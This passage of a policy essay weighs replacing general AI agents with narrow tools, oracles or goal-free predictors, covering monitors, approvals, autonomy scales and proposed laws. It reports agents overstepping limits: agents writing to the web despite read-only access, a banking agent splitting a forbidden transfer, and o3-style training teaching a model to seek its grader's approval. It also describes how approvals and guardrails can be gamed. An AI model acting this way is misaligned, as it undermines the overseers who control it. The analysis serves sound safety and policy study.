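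The general and narrow parts of the system also create different hazards. If the system takes an unauthorised action, such as breaking into a database to get more data, the general part causes it, and removing the protein models wouldn't prevent it. If someone misuses the system, the narrow part may supply the dangerous ability. Urbina's company generated 40,000 toxic candidates without an agent, needing only a narrow model and people who knew how to run it. An agent replaces some of that knowledge, because it can install the software, choose the settings and interpret the output for someone who doesn't know how.

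Combining a language model with a specialised tool can also undo a safeguard in either one. A developer may filter dangerous biology out of the model's training data, but access to a specialised tool can restore some of what was removed. A tool whose main protection was that few people could operate it also loses that protection once agents can operate it.

Physical work still slows these systems down. Fang and colleagues contrast biology with mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed answer almost instantly and at almost no cost, so software can generate and score huge numbers of candidates. Each biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. People are therefore still involved at several steps, ordering materials and running experiments, and any of them could notice that something was wrong. Automated laboratories would replace some of these people.

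A narrow model remains a substitute for a general agent only where no general agent operates it. If a laboratory buys a narrow model and then has a general agent operate it, the laboratory keeps the original hazard and may add another.

### What a supplier can prevent

A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can make it harder to turn into an agent in several ways. It can choose its customers, as OpenAI did in 2020. It can refuse to let them train the model further, which prevents the cheap methods described above. It can also withhold the special format that many models use to specify actions, but this achieves little. METR's basic loop read commands from the model's ordinary text, and any model that can explain how to use a terminal can write such commands.

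Limits on use are more promising, because a model reads far more text when it runs as an agent than when it answers a person's questions. The scaffold resends the whole history at every step, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the model reads about 105,000 tokens over a conversation of 20 exchanges (500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20)). In Hu and colleagues' tests, the strongest Qwen model read an average of 770,000 tokens for one repair in the minimal scaffold and about 4 million when it had to write a whole program. Most people asking questions would stay under a daily limit of 200,000 tokens, but an agent would reach it partway through a typical repair.

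Users could partly get around this limit. When Hu and colleagues added software that shortened the history, the two models they tested processed 54% and 77% less text while writing programs, and their scores fell by only 4 or 5 points. People can also open several accounts. The limit would also affect lawyers who ask a chatbot about long contracts, even though they haven't built an agent. A supplier could look for other signs, such as requests that arrive every few seconds all night, each containing the output of the last command. But this is monitoring, which ranks with guards in the hierarchy of controls and fails in the same ways.

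Keeping a good scaffold secret does little to stop others from turning a model into an agent. Gundlach and colleagues note that the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. METR's results suggest the leak mattered less than it might have, since a bare loop did about as well as that software on unattended work.

Once a supplier releases a model's parameters, it loses all these controls. Users can run the model on their own machines as often as they like and train it on whatever they choose. Licence terms may deter established companies but not criminals. The supplier can therefore limit the model only before release, by deciding what it learns. Shen and colleagues point out that a model that can't reliably write valid requests for tools can't work as a coding agent, whatever else it can do. A developer could in principle filter code and records of tool use out of the training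 data, much as O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology. The model would then be harder to turn into an agent, but it would also be unable to help with programming, one of the main things people want from a language model. Nobody seems to have tested how much retraining it would take to restore the missing skills.

The more basic difficulty is that a supplier has to want to prevent conversion. From Codex in 2021 to the coding agents of 2025, the companies with the most control over these models built the agent loop themselves and charged for it.

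## What substitution costs in performance and competition

Companies presumably built the agent loop into their products because customers would pay for it. A developer that replaces general agents with something safer gives up what those customers were paying for. The size of that loss determines whether the substitute still does the job and whether anyone will adopt it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the best-known case that the loss would be large, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic claim is that agents are worth more because they act without waiting for people. His capability claim is that they also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to compute, observe and learn from. If only the economic claim is true, a tool gives answers as good as an agent's but takes longer and needs more staff. If the capability claim is also true, even the best tool gives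 worse answers, and extra staff won't make up the difference.

### What it costs to wait for a person

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even infinitely fast AI will only double the system's speed. As the AI gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the total time, so the incentive to remove the person grows.

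Suppose an agent has a task with 200 steps and spends 5 seconds on each, so it finishes in about 17 minutes if nobody interrupts it. If someone takes 30 seconds to approve each step, the task takes 117 minutes. A new model that works ten times as fast would finish in under 2 minutes without approvals, but would still take 102 minutes with them. The new model therefore cuts the time by 90% for customers who have dropped approvals and by 13% for those who have kept them.

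This assumes that the approver is always ready. If the approver is in a meeting, a single step could take an hour. A company that ran 1,000 of these tasks a day would need more than 200 full-time employees to approve steps. But if a person working by hand needed 5 minutes per step, the whole task would take nearly 17 hours, so supervised AI would still save almost 15 hours. A company that uses supervised AI can therefore do far better than it would without AI and still lose badly to a competitor that uses unsupervised agents.

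Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubt many claims about superintelligence but largely agree with Gwern on this point. They expect that if a person must approve every action, the person will usually approve without real scrutiny or the product will lose out to a less safe one. They prefer methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, most of which count as guards in the hierarchy of controls.

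Human approval can also make decisions worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the software and won by choosing well among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare opening moves.

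Chess may not be typical. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks expose human limitations so badly. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers give the fast part to a narrow automatic system and leave people in charge of the overall task.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, similarly separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. He expects competition to push people into letting AI guide missiles and trade shares, because delays in those tasks can mean losing. But people have time to choose a strategy, since it guides their actions for months or years. A system that could make excellent strategic decisions could also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could pick one by instinct. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority because they would gain little by giving it up.

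This is persuasive for a board deciding whether to build a factory. It is less helpful for the 200-step task, where no step is urgent but there are too many for a person to consider properly. Much of the work companies now give to agents, such as programming, seems to be of this kind.

### Does acting make a system more capable?

Gwern's simplest argument for the capability claim is that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always choose to just answer. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. Gwern notes that this requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

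Gwern also explains why making choices helps a system learn. Suppose a chemist wants to find the smallest dose of a drug that works, to the nearest milligram, somewhere between 0 and 1,000. Every dose above the threshold works and every dose below it fails. If the chemist picks doses at random, this will take on the order of 1,000 tests. If the chemist can use each result to choose the next dose, they can start at 500, move to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, so ten tests are enough (2^10 is 1,024). Gwern cites a similar theoretical result, that to reach an error of ε, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε if they are random, but only to log(1/ε) if it can choose them.

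Acting also exposes a system to situations that don't appear in human records. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which brought it to professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies too poor for any competent player to try, because those games contain no good replies to them.

Most of Gwern's evidence comes from the neural networks of the late 2010s, and he defines action very broadly. He includes "attention", the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than others. Chatbots have this too, and nobody considers it a dangerous form of autonomy. AlphaGo chose its own moves, but only on a board. The chemist's ten tests would work just as well if a tool suggested each dose and the chemist ran the test. Gwern makes a strong case that choosing helps a system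 learn, but a weaker one that the system must act in the outside world without supervision.

Language models provide mixed evidence. They get most of their broad knowledge from pretraining, in which they predict fixed text without choosing anything. Song and colleagues' coding model gained about 52 percentage points from imitating records of other agents' work and fewer than 4 from its own trial and error. This suggests that a model can learn a lot about acting without acting itself. But the records came from stronger agents, which someone had to build first and which had probably learned partly by trial and error.

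A developer could train a model by letting it act in closed simulations, then sell it only as a tool. This might preserve most of the capability, but the o3 experiments suggest that this kind of training can also teach a model to seek its grader's approval. LawZero's predictor is meant to avoid that tendency by skipping such training, so it would also lack whatever capability the training adds. Nobody can measure that loss until a working predictor exists to compare with an agent.

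Sometimes the same property of a system creates both the commercial benefit and the hazard. Gwern describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and explained that the system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar videos. A predictor trained under consequence-invariance would never receive a reward for doing that, so choosing the safer design here would have meant giving up the improvement.

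### Drexler's alternative to a general agent

Drexler doubts that people need general agents to get general capabilities. He points out that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service requires every skill. People do need a way to get new services, but developing them can itself be a service. If a hospital wanted software to plan its operating theatres, for example, a development system would work out the requirements, then build, test and deliver a narrow system. Drexler calls this arrangement "comprehensive AI services".

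Drexler sees several safety advantages in keeping products separate from the system that develops them. Engineers can test each component, reuse the ones that work, and have independently built systems check one another. He also thinks that efficiency favours narrow components, because effort spent outside the assigned task is wasted, and that optimised components will have no spare capacity for planning world domination.

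In a passage Gwern quotes, Bostrom had already objected that a modern economy contains too many tasks for anyone to write a special-purpose program for each, and that some of the tasks would change before the programs were finished. Drexler's development service is a good answer if it can build new systems quickly and cheaply. But a service that can understand almost any request and write the software for it must itself be very general. Its closest equivalent today is a coding agent, which substitution is supposed to replace.

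Drexler concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that someone will probably build them unless people actively prevent it. The services he proposes can also include agents, as long as these are stable and have bounded tasks. His proposal therefore gives up a single system with open-ended goals but keeps autonomy.

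### Forecasts, proofs and proteins

Whether narrow systems can do the work of general agents depends on the task. In hurricane forecasting, a specialised model leads. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compares forecasts made up to 6 September. Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms better than any other public model in the comparison, which left out the European model. It beat the US National Hurricane Center's official path forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. It only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, where a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. According to Google DeepMind (2026), its model's three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

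Human judgement still helps in hurricane forecasting. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average error but varied widely from one run to the next. The official forecast shifted gradually, and a former branch chief at the center thought it had settled on the right path sooner. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours. Forecasters have time to review each run, so keeping people in charge has little downside.

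Mathematics has moved in the opposite direction, from specialized systems to general ones. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which is silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, which is gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. In 2026, general models moved on to open research problems.

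Mathematicians would therefore lose a lot by giving up general models, but they might lose very little by giving up models' autonomy in the outside world. A model needs time to work on a proof, and perhaps software to check it, but it doesn't need a bank account or an internet connection. An oracle that could think for a long time before answering might be nearly as useful to mathematicians as an agent.

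Protein design is between these two cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), in the first laboratory test GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported 19%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

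The general models did better in other tests. In a second laboratory test, they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. On MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. MotifBench is a computer test, so laboratory work could still change the ranking.

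A laboratory that used only specialised models in late 2026 could therefore still design good proteins. It would mainly lose the convenience of a general model that can take instructions in plain language and write the necessary code. If the internal model's lead holds up in laboratory experiments, doing without general models will become a greater disadvantage.

Narrow models may do best on tasks like hurricane forecasting, where the question always has the same form and there are decades of data to learn from. But three examples are too few to establish this, and in two of them general models have improved relative to narrow ones.

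### Assistants and agents in software

Programming provides the best evidence on the value of autonomy, because programmers used AI assistants for several years before agents became common. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collects results showing that assistants raised productivity by 14% to 15% in customer support and programmers' output by 26% in field experiments. A company that gave up agents could still get gains of this kind.

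*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared an assistant and an agent directly. The researchers recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes on the same type of task with OpenHands, an agent. The tasks were based on problems that existing agents couldn't solve alone. With the agent, task correctness was 35% higher and the students spent about half as much of their own time. Much of the saving came from the agent setting up software and fixing faults by itself. The study was small, and three of its four authors were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

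Larger studies use records of real work. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) follows 518 public software projects that adopted agents and compares them with similar projects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz), published on Cursor's own website, reports a University of Chicago economist's study of companies that use Cursor. In the table, a commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together, and a release is a finished version for users.

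| Study | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Projects with no sign of earlier AI coding tools adopted agents | 36% more commits |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Projects that already used AI coding assistants adopted agents | 3% more commits |
| Demirer and colleagues | Developers adopted autocomplete | 40% more commits, 10% more releases |
| Demirer and colleagues | Developers adopted autocomplete and agents | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |
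| Schulz | Cursor made its agent the default | 39% more merged sets of changes |

The estimate that agents add only 3% once a team has an assistant is very uncertain. The reported standard error is consistent with anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise, and the data come from only 117 projects, most of which adopted agents in mid-2025, when agents were much weaker. A better reason for caution about agents is the study's finding that code became 35% to 43% more complex after projects adopted them, which makes the code harder for people to maintain.

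Demirer and colleagues have far more data, and they find that agents increase the amount of code written much more than the amount of software released. Compared with a developer who has both autocomplete and agents, one with only autocomplete would make half as many commits (1.4 ÷ 2.8) but only about 15% fewer releases (1.10 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.85). Most of the agents' extra output doesn't reach users, because people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to launch. In the researchers' model, even unlimited automatic coding would increase final output by only a limited amount while people do those jobs.

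They also found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces had risen broadly since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months after launch hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data don't cover software that companies write for themselves, where agents could be more valuable.

These results suggest that companies would lose fairly little from substitution for now. But if human review limits the benefit of agents, as Amdahl's law predicts, companies have a strong reason to automate it. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of these bottlenecks. A company that still required people to review everything would then fall further behind.

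Programmers think the benefits are large. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR suspects these answers are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about earlier gaps between AI's perceived and actual benefits. In METR's experiment from early 2025, AI tools reduced experienced developers' productivity by 19%.

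Many of the developers who stayed out of METR's repeat of that experiment did so because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up too low, and METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The refusals also suggest that people would strongly resist a rule against AI at work. It's unclear whether the same developers would accept an assistant in place of an agent, because the experiment required them to give up both.

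### What waiting would cost

Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human that people can have almost everything they want from AI without general agents that match or exceed human experts. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, he says, so AI should give them better tools instead of replacing them. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks waiting is much safer than rushing, because people can build general agents later if they find a safe way, but may not be able to recover from a catastrophe.

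The software results give his view some support, because tools preserve most of the gain in finished products. The mathematics results count against it only if his limits would exclude the general models that produced them. His limits might not exclude those models, because he would allow general oracles.

His argument about waiting depends on how much waiting reduces the danger. In an invented example, if general agents would save 6 million lives a year through better medicine, delaying them by five years would mean 30 million more deaths. If rushing could kill all 8 billion people, waiting would still save more lives on average as long as it lowered that risk by more than 0.375 percentage points (30 million ÷ 8 billion). Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that five more years of research wouldn't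 reduce it, would reasonably refuse to wait.

This calculation also assumes that everyone waits, but competitors may each have a reason not to.

### Two firms that each prefer agents

A simple game with invented numbers shows why firms might adopt agents even if they would all be better off with tools. Two competing firms each choose between tools and agents. If both choose tools, each earns 3. If only one uses agents, it takes customers from its rival and earns 5, while the rival earns 1. If both use agents, neither gains an advantage, both pay for the resulting accidents, and each earns 2.

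| Choices | Payoffs without liability | Payoffs if using agents costs 3 in liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both use tools | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| One uses agents, the other tools | 5 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Both use agents | 2 and 2 | −1 and −1 |

Without liability, each firm does better with agents whatever its rival does. Switching from tools to agents raises a firm's payoff from 3 to 5 if the rival uses tools, and from 1 to 2 if the rival uses agents. Both firms therefore choose agents and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both used tools. With a liability of 3 for using agents, switching to agents lowers a firm's payoff from 3 to 2 if the rival uses tools, and from 1 to −1 if the rival uses agents, so both firms choose tools.

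In this game, any liability above 2 keeps both firms on tools. At 1.5, a firm would still earn more with agents if its rival used tools (3.5 instead of 3), but less if its rival also used agents (0.5 instead of 1). One firm would then use agents and the other would use tools. Firms respond to the liability they expect to pay. A penalty of 30 that courts impose in one case out of ten has an expected cost of 3, but if they impose it in only one case out of twenty, the expected cost is 1.5, which is too low to keep both firms on tools.

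The payoffs for two agent-using firms are the most doubtful part of the example. If agents made both firms productive enough to earn 4 each, the firms would face no dilemma, because they would prefer a world with agents. The harm might then fall on people outside both firms. Liability could still change the firms' choices, but only by making them pay for harm to others, and they would have a strong incentive to lobby against it.

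Narayanan and Kapoor think that races of this kind are common and that regulators know how to stop them. American clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore most of the cost. The race ends, they argue, once regulation makes firms bear that cost. In self-driving cars, the cautious company Waymo has the best safety record, while its more aggressive rival Cruise fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor's counterexample is social media, where it is difficult to make companies pay for the harm their recommendation systems cause because researchers still dispute how much there is.

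By this standard, liability should work fairly well against agents that break into computers, because investigators can often trace a break-in to a particular system. It should work less well against a chatbot that gradually distorts its users' beliefs. Liability can't fully deter a firm from risking a catastrophe, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a reckless company might do enormous damage before it went out of business.

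The result is different if the firms are in different countries and only one country imposes the liability of 3. The firm without liability uses agents whatever its rival does. The other firm then earns 1 with tools or −1 with agents, so it chooses tools, while its rival earns 5. The liability deters one firm from using agents, but that firm earns less as a result.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect less of a race between countries than between companies, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. That is true of self-driving cars but less true of agents that can reach any computer on the internet, since agents built elsewhere can still break into computers in a country that bans its own firms' agents.

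## Partial substitution and rules that would require it

A company that can't realistically give up agents can still use them for fewer tasks, supervise them more closely, or limit what they can do. It can take these measures without anyone else's cooperation. Replacing general agents everywhere is harder for one company to do alone, so some people want governments to require it.

### Using an agent only where a simpler system fails

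In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort systems into five levels by how much an AI model controls the program around it. (They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.) The last column applies their levels to a shop that receives emails about refunds.

| Level | What the model controls | What it does at the shop |
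|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises each email for an employee |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sorts emails into refunds and complaints, and ordinary code does the rest |
| Tool call | How to run a function, including its inputs | Looks up the right order and its price |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Checks the order, contacts the courier and issues the refund |
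| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Rewrites the shop's refund software to handle a new kind of request |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with each level because people hand over more control. If so, a developer should choose the lowest level that does the job. A router could probably handle most of the shop's emails, leaving the agent only the unusual ones, such as one about a parcel that arrived twice. If the shop gets 1,000 emails a day and 50 need the agent, the agent has 50 chances a day to do something reckless instead of 1,000. The total risk is much lower, but each run is as hazardous as before.

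The drawback is that someone has to build and maintain the simpler systems. A general agent that can handle every email may cost more to run but is much less work to set up.

### Lowering autonomy and limiting actions

A developer can also keep the agent and give people a larger part in its work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

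1. As an operator, the user makes the plans and decisions, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or wants permission for a consequential action.
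5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They imagine giving the same model, with the same tools, the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms and the user decides what to read. At level 4, it picks the datasets itself and interrupts the user mainly to ask for a password. A hospital could likewise let an agent reformat its staff rota at level 5 but keep it at level 1 for anything to do with prescriptions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

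People asked to approve an agent's actions may stop reading what they approve. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually persuading them to accept riskier actions. They also point out that an agent that can earn money for itself after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. Approvals are administrative controls, which rank near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls.

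Taking away an agent's tools restricts it even when nobody is watching. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from "agency", by which they mean the capacity to act intentionally. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent that can read a company's accounts but has no way to make transfers can't empty them. Removing tools limits how bad an accident can be, much as storing less of a toxic substance does at a chemical plant.

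Limiting an agent's actions works only if the limit holds. OpenAI's agents had permission to read the web but not to write to it, and they found a way to write anyway. Mitchell and colleagues note that at their first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, which gives developers a way to prevent security breaches. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create breaches that no developer foresaw. Limits on actions are therefore least reliable in programming, where agents have been especially popular.

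### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They reviewed research, product descriptions and industry surveys, then considered how higher levels of autonomy affect 14 values. They found that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for efficiency and helpfulness, but mainly increases the risks for safety, security and privacy. They saw no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they recommend systems that leave people some control.

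One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence for human checks, but those people had independent information. Someone who approves an agent's steps may see only what the agent shows them.

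Supporters of full autonomy say that it could help scientists understand human intelligence or compensate for human irrationality, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, could help end hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even AGI should leave people some control. This reply works only if people can keep that control without losing most of the benefits.

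Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they describe two possible exceptions. The first is a task so complicated that people make the result worse by intervening, as human players eventually did in advanced chess. The second is an agent that works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The second exception depends on the environment actually being closed, and in Anthropic's incidents the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake.

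The definition of full autonomy can also be criticized. In their table, Mitchell and colleagues define it as creating and running new code, which would include ordinary coding agents. In the text, they add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent that stays inside a well-built test environment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The simulated banking agent that split a forbidden $2,000 transfer into two used a ready-made tool and wrote no code. Whether an agent writes code is therefore an imperfect guide to how hazardous it is, and what its actions can affect matters at least as much.

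### One predictor, two uses

Developers could use a goal-free predictor such as Scientist AI to replace an agent or to check one. These uses belong at different levels of the hierarchy of controls.

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new database. An engineer could ask the predictor how likely each method is to lose data, then do the work. This is substitution, because no AI agent is involved. Alternatively, an agent could do the work while the predictor estimates each command's chance of causing harm and software blocks those above a threshold. The predictor is then a guardrail, and the company relies on it to stop an agent that still has whatever aims it learned in training.

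In an invented example, a company's agents issue 100,000 commands a day, 10 of them harmful. If the guardrail catches 95% of the harmful ones, one gets through every two days on average. If it also blocks 1% of the harmless ones, the staff face about 1,000 false alarms a day, which gives them a strong reason to raise the threshold for blocking.

A predictor might still make a better guardrail than the ones companies use now. If a company has one language model monitor another, the monitor may share the agent's unwanted aims. A predictor without goals would have no reason to help the agent.

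In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that LawZero is starting with a guardrail because "what the world is demanding and building" is agents with goals. A guardrail can make those agents safer fairly soon, because estimating the harm from an action doesn't require an agent. Bengio said he had previously talked mostly about using predictors as safe oracles.

Bengio's next step is to build an agent from the predictor, which would rate possible actions against a safety goal as well as the user's goal. He told Wiblin that modified training could give this agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor. LawZero's safety case doesn't establish this, because it doesn't cover such agents. If Bengio is right, his agent would also be a substitute, but it would replace a more hazardous agent with a less hazardous one, and people would still be handing over control.

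Bengio also said that competition keeps the leading companies focused on small changes to their current methods. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while training a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions. He thinks technical work won't be enough without international agreements, partly because anyone could remove the guardrail.

### Rules that would make substitution compulsory

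The Future of Life Institute proposes legal requirements that depend on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. It also proposes a limit on computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as multiplications).

| Risk tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
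| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | National authorities audit its safety |
| RT2 | Strong in two | The developer registers with a national authority | Authorities approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | A national authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system is controllable, secure and hard to misuse, with an off switch nobody can remove |
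| RT4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban on RT4 would last until countries agreed to lift it. The rules for RT3 would in effect be a ban for now, because the Future of Life Institute wants developers to prove mathematically that such a system will never resist being turned off, and nobody can yet do this for a large language model. The institute hopes that AI will soon write powerful software that people can verify in this way.

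A company that removed autonomy from its AI system would move from RT3 to RT2, where the requirements are easier to meet but still demanding. The institute compares them to those for nuclear power, where American operators must show that the annual risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. AI developers have no accepted way to calculate such a figure for a chatbot. The rules might therefore lead some companies to skip general chatbots and build narrow tools in RT1, which need only an audit.

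Aguirre proposes similar tiers, but would start with liability because legislators could introduce it faster. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Each company involved could be liable for the whole amount, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or "passive", or that it was safe and controllable. This would reward companies for choosing a substitute. In the two-firm game, it would add a cost only for the firm that uses agents.

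His limits on computation are mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They are the same as the institute's. Companies would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP. By his figures, the speed limit is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can deliver, and a cluster running at that speed would reach the training limit in about four months. In March 2025 he wrote that no developer had yet used enough computation to reach the training limit.

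The best-known public demand is also about superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, quoted in *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures. In its polling, 64% agreed and 5% supported the status quo, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The statement's introduction contrasts AI tools with superintelligence, which it defines as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would therefore not require anyone to replace an agent below that level, however autonomous it was.

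### The American bills of 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar ban in the US Congress. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. It would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

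The bill would pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons.

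The bill limits generality and capability, whereas Aguirre's liability rule also depends on autonomy. The bill would ban an oracle that was as good as people at most intellectual work, even if it could only answer questions. It would therefore rule out one of the main substitutes for general agents as well as the agents themselves.

Some AI company employees support the Sanders bill. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes researchers and engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but says the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans controlled at the time.

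Two other bills from 2026 don't require substitution either. A March draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would halt construction of new AI data centers, which limits computation regardless of its use. The Stop Rogue AI Act targets agents, but according to Common Dreams it would only have the US standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying them safely.

### Where the line falls for one current model

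OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. It clearly counts as both general and intelligent, since the institute classified older models that way, GPT-4 as general and o3 as intelligent.

Astra's autonomy is harder to classify. The institute asks whether a system can do many-step tasks without much human oversight. Under Aguirre's version, a system also counts if it "can easily be made to" do them. The table applies each scale or rule to Astra both as a plain chatbot and as an unsupervised coding agent.

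| Scale or rule | Astra as a chatbot | Astra as an unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Simple processor | Fully autonomous agent |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1 (user is an operator) | Level 5 (user is an observer) |
| Future of Life Institute | RT2 | RT3 |
| Aguirre | RT3 | RT3 |
| Sanders and Casar | Banned if Brockman is right | Banned if Brockman is right |

It might also fall into RT4, but that depends on how much computation OpenAI used, and there seems to be no public figure.

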